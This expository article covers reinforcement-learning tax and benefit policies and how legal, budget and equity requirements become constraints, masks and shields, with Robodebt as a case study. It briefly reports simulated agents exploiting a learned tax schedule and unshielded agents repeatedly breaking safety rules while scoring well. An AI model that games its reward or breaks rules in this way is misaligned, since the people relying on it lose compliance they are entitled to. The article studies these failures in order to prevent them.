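# Legal, budget and equity constraints on learned economic policies

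## What a learned economic policy is and what limits it must respect

A learned economic policy is a rule for choosing government actions, such as tax rates, transfers or enforcement steps, based on observed conditions. A computer finds the rule by trial and error or from past records. Economists have traditionally derived such rules by hand from simplified models of an economy. Since about 2020, researchers have also searched for them with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts towards actions that score well.

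A government usually needs more from a policy than a high score. The policy must comply with tax law and stay within the budget, and voters or a constitution may also require that its gains and burdens be distributed acceptably across the population. A guardrail is a legal, budget or equity requirement as a law or government states it, and a constraint is the mathematical form in which a programmer gives that requirement to the optimiser. The choice of form determines how far the optimiser can sacrifice the requirement for a better score.

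### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning treats a problem as a series of steps. At each step the program observes a state (last year's incomes, say, and the current tax rates), chooses an action (new rates) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance. A policy, written $\pi$, assigns to every state an action, or a set of probabilities for choosing among several. One run from beginning to end is an episode. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards:

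$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 60 today. Because the sum includes future rewards, the program can learn to accept a loss this year for a larger gain later. This set-up is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state holds all the information needed to predict the next one.

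The words "policy" and "agent" can confuse economists because they have different meanings in reinforcement learning, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. To an economist, a policy is a tax or subsidy that a government sets, and an agent is a person or a firm. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any decision rule and an agent is the program that follows it, so a learned tax policy is a policy in both senses.

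Learning by trial and error takes millions of trials, and no country can try out millions of tax schedules. Developers therefore nearly always train the policy in a simulator, then freeze it and put it to use. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy. Rawat adds that these algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any visible sign. The alternative is to learn from a fixed set of administrative records. This avoids the need for a simulated economy, but the records show only what followed from the actions officials took, often for reasons nobody wrote down.

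### Rules for an economy and decisions on cases

Some learned policies set one rule for everybody, such as an income tax schedule. People then respond by working less, trading differently or shifting their income. The designer has to predict those responses to work out how much revenue the rule will raise.

Other learned policies decide case by case whom to audit, visit or help. Rawat describes one that the economist Sakaguchi derived in 2024 from the records of 1,877 pupils in Project STAR, a class-size experiment in Tennessee. The rule places a kindergarten pupil in a small class if the teacher has at most 19 years of experience, and otherwise in a regular class with an aide. It decides again before first grade, using test scores. Sakaguchi did not let the rule use gender or ethnicity, which is a simple guardrail. The estimated gain over putting everyone in small classes was 1.27%, without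 a confidence interval, and no school has tried the rule. An agency can often keep this kind of policy within budget by counting cases. If it has money for 500 home visits, it can stop at 500.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, built the economy-wide example that most later work starts from. Their main simulated economy is a grid on which four agents gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. A builder earns between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on skill. An agent's utility rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with the labour it performs. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

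Each agent learns to maximise its own utility, while a planner sets tax rates at the start of each year and learns to maximise social welfare. The planner observes incomes, holdings and market prices but not skill. Learning is unstable because the best behaviour for the agents depends on the tax rates, and the best tax rates depend on how the agents behave. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages. The agents first learned in an economy without taxes, then faced nearly random rates until they could respond sensibly to any schedule. The planner began to optimise only after that.

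The tax has seven income brackets with fixed boundaries, and the planner chooses a marginal rate for each, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. A marginal rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. If the rates are 10% up to 9 coins, 20% from 9 to 39, 30% from 39 to 84 and 40% from 84 to 160, an agent with an income of 100 coins owes 0.9 + 6 + 13.5 + 6.4 = 26.8 coins.

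At the end of the year the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. If $T(z_i)$ is the tax on agent $i$'s income and there are $N$ agents, agent $i$'s coins change by

$$\Delta C_i = -T(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} T(z_j)$$

If four agents pay 60, 20, 15 and 5 coins, each gets 25 back, and the net changes are −35, +5, +10 and +20.

For the planner's reward, Zheng and colleagues used two welfare functions, that is, formulas that combine the wellbeing of many people into one number. One is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with more weight on the poor. The other is equality times productivity. Productivity is the sum of all coins, and equality is

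$$\text{eq} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}, \qquad \text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N\sum_i C_i}$$

so that 1 means equal holdings and 0 means that one agent has everything. Take four agents with 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. Productivity is 200, the Gini index is 0.5, equality is one third and welfare is about 67. Under a steeper tax the same agents might work less and end with 30, 35, 40 and 75 coins. Productivity drops to 180, equality rises to 0.74 and welfare doubles to 133.

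### Results against the Saez formula

The main yardstick was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at income $z$ as

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

where $G(z)$ is the weight that society places on people who earn more than $z$, $a(z)$ describes the shape of the income distribution, and the elasticity $e(z)$ measures how strongly income responds to the share that people keep. Much hangs on the elasticity. With $G = 0.4$ and $a = 1.5$, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

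In the experiment, a standard regression on the simulated data produced an elasticity of 0.87, but the Saez tax performed best with a value of about 3, so Zheng and colleagues used that value in the comparison. They attribute much of the gap between the two values to trade between agents, which the Saez formula ignores. When the tax rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, the prices of both fell, and the poorest agents earned less, although their incomes never came near that bracket.

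In a one-step economy of 100 agents, which satisfies the Saez formula's assumptions, the learned tax came out almost the same as the Saez tax, which is a useful check on the method. In the four-agent trading economy, the learned tax scored about 8% higher than the Saez tax on weighted utility and about 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents on a similar map, the margins were about 2% and 8.6%.

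The winning schedule set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates on either side, and high earners learned to exploit it by alternating rich and poor years. In a simplified version, the rate is zero up to 9 coins, 10% from 9 to 39, 60% from 39 to 160 and 10% from 160 to 510. An agent that earns 165 coins in each of two years pays 152.2 in total. If it earns 30 in one year and 300 in the next, it pays 91.7 on the same total income. The agents did not do this under a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. The reported gains already account for the avoidance, but a legislature might well object to a tax that rewards it.

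Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking depends on the welfare function and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out, such as emigrating or hiding income, which agents on a grid cannot do. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their own results are not ready for use as real-world policy.

In a later experiment, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, replaced everything the planner observes with constants and found no change in its performance. In that economy, a fixed schedule does as well as one that reacts to events, which raises doubts about how much of the earlier method's complexity was necessary. This is fairly good news for lawmakers, because a statute can contain a fixed schedule.

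### Larger simulators and language-model planners

Simulated economies have since grown much larger. In *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government together. They ran everything on graphics processors, which cut the training time from days to hours. TaxAI, a 2024 simulator that Rawat reviews, has up to 10,000 households and takes its parameters from US data.

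In *EconGym*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the wood-and-stone economy is too far from reality for its policies to transfer. Their platform has 25 example problems and 11 types of participant, including pension authorities, central banks and monopolists, and it also supports up to 10,000 agents. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds governments that compete for mobile capital. With two governments, its algorithm produced a 5.0% lower Gini index of income and 4.1% higher average output than a standard method that trains each participant independently.

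Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced the specially trained planner network with a general language model. The prompt describes the setting and lists earlier policy choices with their results, and the model proposes the next one. In three simulated social dilemmas, two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, found good policies in far fewer trials than five other methods. In two of the three dilemmas, the AI Economist's training method was matched or beaten by a simple bandit algorithm, which mostly repeats the best option so far and occasionally tries another at random.

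Some obstacles remain even at scale. In *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, Tilbury (2022) listed four reasons why governments had made little use of simulated economies: they need a lot of computing power, people are hard to represent, the results are opaque, and they vary from one run to the next. Tilbury judged that learning helps only with representing people. Graphics processors have since made the computing demands easier to meet. Opacity matters most for a policy that has to be defended in court or in parliament, and Zheng and colleagues conceded that they could give no intuitive explanation of their tax schedules.

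### Law, budget and equity in one design

The AI Economist already respects a requirement of each kind, and each sits in a different part of the program.

The actions available to the planner define the legal form of the tax. The planner cannot propose an eighth bracket, a rate of 37% or a special rate for a particular taxpayer, because no such action exists. It also cannot change rates during the year. An action mask lists the actions permitted at each moment and gives all others zero probability, and until the next year begins, the only permitted action is to do nothing.

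The net changes in the formula above sum to zero, so the budget balances whatever rates the planner picks and however badly it has learned. This guarantee is easy to provide because the government has no other spending. The governments in Guo and colleagues' work spend and borrow, so their budgets do not balance automatically. Their objective multiplies the logarithm of output by one minus the Gini index and has no term for debt, so a debt limit would have to be added separately.

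Equality is part of the objective and has no required minimum, so the planner can trade it for output. An economy with 400 coins and an equality of one third scores 133, the same as the economy above with 180 coins and an equality of 0.74.

The bracket structure and the balanced budget are hard constraints, meaning that no gain in the objective can justify breaking them. Equality is not a constraint here. Many guardrails don't fit neatly into any of these places. For example, a relief programme may have a spending cap but a caseload that depends on the weather or the business cycle. The cap applies to the total of all payments, so whether the programme exceeds it depends partly on chance.

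### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model for such cases is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It keeps the states, actions and reward of the ordinary model and adds one or more costs, each with a limit. In the notation of Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, lightly adapted, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^{t}\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d_i \quad\text{for every } i$$

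For a relief programme, the reward might be the number of households that stay above the poverty line. The first cost $c_1$ would be the money paid out at each step, and its limit $d_1$ would be the year's appropriation. A cost can be any quantity that should stay low, so $c_2$ might count wrongly refused claims. A policy that meets all the limits is feasible, and if no policy does, the set of constraints is infeasible.

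The costs have their own discount factor, $\gamma_c$. With $\gamma_c = 0.95$, an overspend ten steps ahead counts for only about 60% of its size. Setting $\gamma_c = 1$ over a finite period counts every payment in full, as an auditor of public money would.

The CMDP is convenient because the reward and the costs are both sums over time. Standard learning methods therefore work once the algorithm gives each cost an adjustable weight, or multiplier. Its drawback is that the definition limits only the average of each cost, denoted by $\mathbb{E}$.

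### Four senses in which a constraint can hold

"Stays within budget" can mean at least four things. Here $c$ is the money spent at one step, $\xi_t$ is a limit for step $t$, $d$ is a limit for the whole run, and $\delta$ is a small probability.

| The constraint holds | Formula | For a relief fund with one run per year |
|---|---|---|
| at every step | $c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi_t$ for all $t$, with probability 1 | No month's spending exceeds that month's cap |
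| in every run | $\Pr\left(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right)=1$ | No year ends over budget |
| with a stated probability | $\Pr\left(\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right)\ge 1-\delta$ | With $\delta=0.05$, at most one year in twenty ends over budget |
| on average | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$ | The mean over many possible years is within budget |

A policy that complies in every run also complies on average and with any stated probability. Monthly caps guarantee the annual limit only if they add up to no more than the annual budget, and they can block useful spending that the annual budget would allow. Twelve caps of 2 million keep a fund within 25 million a year, but they also stop it from spending 6 million in the month of a flood, even if it has spent little so far that year. A limit that must hold only with a stated probability doesn't restrict how large the rare violations can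 be. If a fund may exceed its limit in 5% of years, it can comply by spending nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 10 billion in the remaining one, an average of 100 million a year.

Average compliance is the weakest protection against a bad year. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example that is easy to restate in terms of public money. Suppose a fund has a budget of 25 million a year, and in 100 simulated years it spends nothing in 90 and 100 million in each of the other 10. Its mean spending is 10 million, so the policy satisfies the CMDP with 15 million to spare, but in one year out of ten the treasury has to find 75 million that nobody appropriated. The policy would still comply with 25 such years in 100, because the mean would then be exactly 25 million. A constraint with $\delta = 0.05$ rules out even the original policy.

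Tetteh and Fleming also measured the size of such overruns by testing five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per run. The worst tenth of runs cost on average between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average across all runs, so these figures partly reflect algorithms that missed even the weaker target of keeping the mean within the limit. The clearest case of an overrun hidden by the mean was an algorithm with a mean cost of 19, whose worst tenth of runs averaged 139. These ratios come from robots and are a poor guide to the size of overruns in benefit payments, but the same problem applies there because a constraint on the mean cannot distinguish between two policies with the same mean cost.

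Stronger guarantees are harder to compute. An average total is a sum of one-step averages, so an algorithm can handle it one step at a time. The probability of an overspend, however, depends on the whole run. For example, whether a payment of 5 million in November breaks the limit depends on everything the fund has paid since January. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add the remaining budget to the state so that the algorithm can again work step by step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem, that a policy may meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method limits each action, and a controller recalculates that limit from the remaining budget and time. A fund that had spent 22 of its 25 million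 by November could then commit at most 3 million more, however large the expected benefit of the next payment.

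## Legal requirements: removing forbidden actions

The AI Economist's planner cannot break its rules on tax brackets because none of its available actions would break them. Policies that decide individual cases need a more flexible method, since the same action can be lawful for one person and unlawful for another. For example, the law might let a tax office garnish wages (take part of a debtor's pay) only after sending a notice. Before every decision, the program therefore has to check each action against the facts of the case and discard any that would be unlawful.

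### Turning a statute into a test

The test is a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if action $a$ is lawful given the facts $s$, and 0 otherwise. Somebody has to write this function from a text drafted for lawyers. The most promising laws for this are those that already describe a calculation, such as the rules for tax, family benefits, pensions and fixed penalties. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) call this "computational law" in *Catala*. Its categories are well defined, and applying it doesn't generally require judgement.

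Even computational law is awkward to program, because later provisions can change earlier ones. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code exempts the profit on the sale of a home if the seller owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the exemption at \$250,000, and the next raises the cap to \$500,000 for certain married couples. Another denies the exemption to anyone who used it for another sale in the past two years. The first paragraph alone would exempt a profit of \$400,000 in full. Under the whole section, a single seller owes tax on \$150,000 of it, a qualifying couple owes nothing, and a seller who claimed the exemption last year owes tax on the full amount.

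Merigoux and colleagues worked with lawyers to design Catala, a programming language that follows this structure. Each quantity has a default value and a tree of exceptions, and the program uses the default only when no exception applies. The code for each paragraph of the law sits next to the text, so that a lawyer can compare the two.

Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to encode the entire French family benefits calculation, which rests on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. They then compared their program with the French government's online simulator, whose code is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. The results matched in every case they could test. They found a mistake only when they read the OpenFisca code, which applied an income cap to one-child families in overseas territories even though the law exempts them. Outsiders could find the error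 and have it fixed because OpenFisca's code was public.

Review by lawyers is of limited help in catching errors, at least after brief training. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students the Catala version of Section 121 with one inequality sign deliberately reversed. After a question session, seven students said they could certify the code as correct, but five of those seven had not spotted the error and so were ready to approve a program that misapplied the statute. Merigoux and colleagues still found the result encouraging for a two-hour course.

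A program can also determine which actions are lawful while it runs. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, translated the current state and the applicable rules into a formal logic and used a theorem prover to derive whether an action complied. Neufeld used the result to decide when to penalize the learner, but it could also serve as $\varphi$.

### From the test to an action mask

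An action mask applies the test to every action and rescales the probabilities of those that pass. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}\varphi(s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

Suppose a policy for collecting tax debts gives a probability of 0.5 to garnishing wages, 0.3 to phoning the debtor and 0.2 to waiting. The office has not yet sent a notice, so the law forbids garnishing. Its probability is set to 0, and the other two are divided by their sum, 0.5. This gives 0.6 for phoning and 0.4 for waiting, so phoning is still one and a half times as likely as waiting.

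In a neural network, the programmer gets this result by replacing the forbidden action's score with a very large negative number, such as −100 million, before the network converts scores to probabilities. This mask also changes what the network learns. If the office phones and the call goes well, a standard update without the mask would shift the three scores in the proportions −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. With the mask, the shifts are 0, +0.4 and −0.4. The forbidden action's score does not change because the program could not choose that action. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that this is a correct learning step for the masked policy, so the mask does not bias the search for the best lawful policy.

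When the number of states is small, a linear program can find the policy directly. Its unknowns are the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. *Next Best Action* (Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework for targeting discounts offered by the ride-hailing company Lyft, rules out ineligible state-action pairs by fixing their unknowns at zero. Its policy defaults to no intervention in states that the solution never reaches. A public agency could copy that default only where the law doesn't require it to act.

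### Why the mask belongs in training

A programmer can also train a policy without the rule and block unlawful actions once it is in use. Both approaches prevent the same actions, but the resulting policies can perform very differently.

Suppose a debt case lasts two months. A phone call brings in 10 on average and a notice brings in nothing. Garnishing brings in 100 and closes the case, but it is lawful only if the office sent a notice the month before. A policy trained without this rule learns to phone and then garnish, for a total of 110. If the office blocks the garnishing and phones again instead, it collects 20. A policy trained with unlawful actions masked learns to send a notice and then garnish, and collects 100. The law therefore reduces collections by 10, and applying it only after training reduces them by another 80. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*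 (2025) describes the same problem in robots, where a safety check added at deployment can force safe but inferior behaviour.

A policy trained with a mask still needs the mask afterwards. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, where most combinations of unit and command are invalid. On the largest map, the masked agents scored 40. When they removed the mask after training, the average score fell to 17.4, and the agents issued about 150 invalid commands per game. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain that the score drops because a network that never has to distinguish valid from invalid actions does not learn to do so. They trained a second output to predict validity, and using it in place of the true mask lowered the score in their game by only 2%. A government,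 though, would do better to check whether an action is lawful than to rely on a prediction that it probably is.

Teaching the rule through penalties can also discourage the learner from taking an action where it is lawful. Each penalty for an invalid action lowers its score in the current state, and because states share the network's weights, the score also falls in states where the action would be valid. Zabounidis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of an action that is valid only in a state not yet visited is at most $e^{-K}/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ grows with training. With four actions and $K=3$, that limit is about 1.2%. A learner could therefore abandon garnishing, which is lawful in few cases but valuable in those, before it reached one of them.

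An agent can score well and still break the rules. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without safeguards reached a reasonable score in a small grid world but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that agents without safeguards reached unsafe states even after training in all but one of its environments.

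### Legal stages and shields

The notice rule depends on earlier events, so the current debt and income are not enough to apply it. The usual solution is to add the legal stage to the state. A debt might be at "no notice", "notice sent", "appeal pending" or "final", and each action or deadline can move it to another stage. With 1,000 combinations of other facts, four stages give 4,000 states. The program can then apply the mask using only the current state, and the learning algorithm can assign value to sending a notice based on the later actions it makes legal.

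Some actions are lawful when taken but make a later breach inevitable. Suppose a statute lets an agency freeze a bank account but requires a hearing within 14 days, and the agency cannot lift a freeze without one. If the tribunal can hear only ten cases in that time, the eleventh freeze is lawful on its own, but someone will not get a hearing by the deadline.

A shield blocks actions that could lead to a rule violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield by treating the problem as a game against the environment. The algorithm works backwards from the states that break the rule, marking every state from which bad luck could force a violation whatever the agent does. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a marked state. In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres and its valve must stay open for at least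 three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

To build a shield, the programmer needs to know the limits of what the environment can do, but not how likely each outcome is. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, needed to know the maximum inflow. For the frozen accounts, the programmer would need to know the smallest number of hearings the tribunal might hold in a fortnight. If a strike could reduce that number to zero, the shield would forbid every freeze.

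Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when a rule tolerates some risk of violation, no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a case is equally likely to be of type A or type B, each type offers one action that always causes a violation, and the rule tolerates violations in up to half of all cases. A policy that takes this action only in type A complies, and so does one that takes it only in type B. A shield that leaves both policies alone has to allow the action in both types, so it also allows a policy that causes a violation in every case. To guarantee compliance, the designer has to choose which lawful policies the shield will interfere with.

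### Masks, shields and vetoes compared

A veto acts after the policy has chosen an action. An automatic veto can replace an unlawful action with a fixed fallback or with the policy's next-ranked lawful action. If the action is an amount of money, the veto can also replace it with the nearest permitted amount, as the next section does for budgets. With a human veto, an official decides whether the action goes ahead.

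| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask used in training and afterwards | No action that fails the legal test | A test of every action at every decision; no protection against breaches that become unavoidable later |
| Shield | No violation now or later, in any course of events the model covers | A model of the environment, more computation, and the loss of some lawful actions |
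| Automatic veto at deployment | The same as the test or shield behind it | Worse results, because the policy did not plan for the rule |
| Human veto | Nothing certain, but an official can weigh facts and terms that no program can test | Staff time for every case reviewed, and decisions that vary between reviewers |

An agency can attach the automatic veto to a finished policy, including one bought from a supplier that won't reveal how it works. The veto can also operate during training, so the learner has a chance to adapt. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty each time the check intervened improved the results. Masking is therefore not always the best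 method for learning, even when it gives the same safety guarantee as the others.

### Open terms and totals

Many statutes require officials to act "reasonably" or to choose a "proportionate" measure. Whether garnishing the wages of a parent with a sick child is proportionate depends on facts that may not be in the database, and on arguments that a court might accept for one family and reject for another. A programmer can substitute a numerical limit, such as 10% of pay, but the program then enforces the programmer's rule instead of the statute's standard. The number may still be useful as an outer limit if the legislature or the responsible agency adopts it openly.

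Engineers normally reject an action when they are unsure it is safe. The safety tests that Krasowski and colleagues describe may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one. An agency can often treat coercive measures such as garnishment the same way. But with benefits, refusing a payment to somebody entitled to it is as unlawful as paying somebody who is not. When eligibility depends on a legal term that is open to interpretation, neither paying nor refusing is a safe default, so the test needs a third result that sends the case to an official.

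Other legal duties concern totals. If a law limits wrongful benefit refusals to 2% of all refusals, no single refusal breaks it, and nobody knows at the time which refusals are wrong. A mask can enforce a limit on a running count, such as the earlier limit of 500 home visits, if the state includes that count. Limiting an error rate or an expected difference between groups requires a constraint on the policy as a whole. Ramachandiran and colleagues put limits on individual actions and on totals in the same linear program. Eligibility fixes individual unknowns at zero, while a cap on how often the company sends a promotion limits a sum. Data protection law can also limit what the policy may observe, as it did for the Greek border-testing system described later.

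### Wrong facts, disputed definitions and new rules

Even a clear prohibition can be misapplied when a system translates its text into actions. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues tested this in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine squares. A rule put the central square off limits unless the robot first obtained permission at a checkpoint. The planner discarded every move that it predicted would break the rule.

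The robot complied in 64.7% of 400 runs, compared with about 11% for a version without the legal check. A version that knew the cube's exact position complied in 93%, so most of the remaining violations came from mistaken predictions of where the cube would end up. Those mistakes also led to wrongful penalties. Another rule required the robot to leave the central square if it was there unlawfully, but 68 of the 129 orders to leave were issued when the cube was not in the square. An agency with outdated addresses or incomes would make similar mistakes even if it had encoded the law well.

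The definition of "in the square" mattered just as much. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under several readings of the rule. If only the cube's centre counts, and only when the cube is at rest, 97.8% of runs complied. If any part of the cube counts at any moment, 65.5% did. They note that a legislator drafting the rule would never see this choice, because it arises only when an engineer builds the system. Benefit law contains many similar choices, such as whether a student who comes home at weekends belongs to the household.

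Laws also change while cases are under way. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues waited until partway through each run to revoke the permission to enter the central square. The cube was in the square then in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had a valid permission. The program had a rule for leaving the square, and the cube left by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. A tax office that changes its mask overnight needs the equivalent of a transitional provision for debtors whose cases began under the old law.

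A new prohibition takes effect as soon as the programmer updates the test. *Follow the STARs* (2025) counts this as an advantage of keeping the safeguard separate from the policy, since it is often enough to recompute the safeguard alone. The policy will then comply, although it may plan badly until the agency retrains it. When a prohibition is removed, the agency has to retrain the policy before the new freedom is of much use, because a policy that has never been free to try an action has no experience of its results.

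### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of an automated rule that was itself unlawful. Officials specified a fixed calculation, so it was not a learned policy, but a mask would have enforced that calculation as reliably as a correct one.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Its first phase covered 866,857 possible overpayments, according to the inquiry report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia. An automated system compared the annual pay employers reported to the tax office with what recipients declared to the welfare agency. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which treats annual earnings as if they were spread evenly over the year. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that this assumption is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard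 full-time hours, particularly students.

In a simplified example, a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then has no income for 13 fortnights and claims benefits only for that period. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 300 dollars a fortnight. The student is entitled to the full benefit because they earn nothing while claiming it. Averaging their income over the year gives 500 dollars a fortnight, which makes each payment appear 100 dollars too high and produces a debt of 1,300 dollars that the student does not owe.

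According to Level 27 Chambers, the Federal Court declared in 2021 that debts raised under Australia's Robodebt scheme were invalid, subject to some conditions, where the government had relied solely on averaged tax-office income. Jenkins (2021), in *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*, reports that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A\$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. A further settlement followed after new evidence emerged from the inquiry. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put it at A\$548.5 million.

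This failure happened because nobody properly checked whether the calculation was legal before it ran, not because the rule contained an open term. The headnote to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029* (2026) lists the failure of ministers and public servants to establish that the scheme was unlawful. The rule was arithmetic, which a language such as Catala can easily express. The court's declaration would itself make a workable test, which would forbid a debt notice when averaged annual income is the only evidence.

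### Should agencies encode the law?

The case for encoding is strongest where the law is already a calculation. Agencies already run these rules on computers, often in code that few people can read. Publishing a version linked to the statute lets outsiders find mistakes, as happened with OpenFisca. Encoding also forces lawyers and programmers to settle ambiguities before they affect anybody. In a learned policy, a mask also blocks forbidden actions even if the training went badly. New York's tax department used a catalogue of such rules in the debt-collection system described later.

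Legal scholars have long doubted how far this can go. Merigoux and colleagues trace the debate to Layman Allen, who proposed in 1956 that symbolic logic could remove ambiguity from statutes, but held that courts would and should still fill the gaps in legislation. Philip Leith reviewed later legal expert systems and attributed their failure partly to the difficulty of translating law into code and partly to the distance between lawyers and programmers. Allen's point about courts is harder to address with better software, because a court interprets a provision after hearing the person affected, while an encoding applies an interpretation fixed in advance to everybody. A mistake that an individual official might make once can then recur in hundreds of thousands of cases.

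These objections count against encoding open terms and treating the code as final. They are weaker against a mask for rules with clear conditions, provided that people can challenge both the facts and the test. Waldner and colleagues propose giving each rule the exact definition its drafters had in mind, which would at least let others review the engineer's choices. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a clear way for those affected to seek review, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The Australian government promised to consider such a framework, along with a statutory body to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

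## Budget requirements: caps, balance rules and uncertain costs

A budget limits a total across many decisions, whereas an action mask applies to one decision at a time. To turn a budget into a constraint, a programmer needs to know which total the law limits, over what period, and how accurately it can be predicted.

### Four forms of budget requirement

In the formulas below, $g_t$ is spending on services and transfers in year $t$, $R_t$ is revenue, $D_t$ is the debt at the start of the year and $r$ is the interest rate on that debt.

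| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per period | $g_t\le b_t$ | Each year's spending stays within that year's limit |
| Total over several years | $\sum_{t=1}^{h} g_t\le B$ | Spending over $h$ years stays within $B$, whatever the timing |
| Balanced budget | $g_t+rD_t=R_t$ | Revenue covers spending and interest, so the debt stays the same |
| Debt ceiling | $D_{t+1}=(1+r)D_t+g_t-R_t\le \bar D$ | The government may borrow until its debt reaches $\bar D$ |

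Suppose a government owes 500 at 4% interest and raises 300 a year. Interest takes 20, so under a balanced budget it can spend 280. Under a debt ceiling of 510 it could spend 290 this year, which would bring its debt to the ceiling. Next year's interest would be 20.4, and spending could not exceed 279.6. The ceiling then works like a balance rule, and any fall in revenue forces an equal cut in spending.

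Spending caps are easier to guarantee than balance rules or debt ceilings, because a government decides its spending but only influences its revenue. A later section covers the escape clauses that fiscal laws often include for emergencies.

### Letting one item absorb the difference

The simplest way to guarantee a balanced budget is to leave one item open and calculate it last. In the AI Economist that item is the equal payment to every agent, and the government has no other expenses. If it also pays for schools and interest, at a combined cost of $F_t$, the payment to each of $N$ households becomes

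$$\text{transfer}_t=\frac{R_t-F_t}{N}$$

However, whoever receives the open item carries all the risk. With ten households, revenue of 100 and fixed expenses of 70, each household receives 3. If revenue falls by 10%, each receives 2, a third less. If revenue falls to 60, every household, including the poorest, has to pay 1. The programmer can prevent this by setting a minimum of zero, but then the budget no longer balances automatically and the government has to borrow or cut something else.

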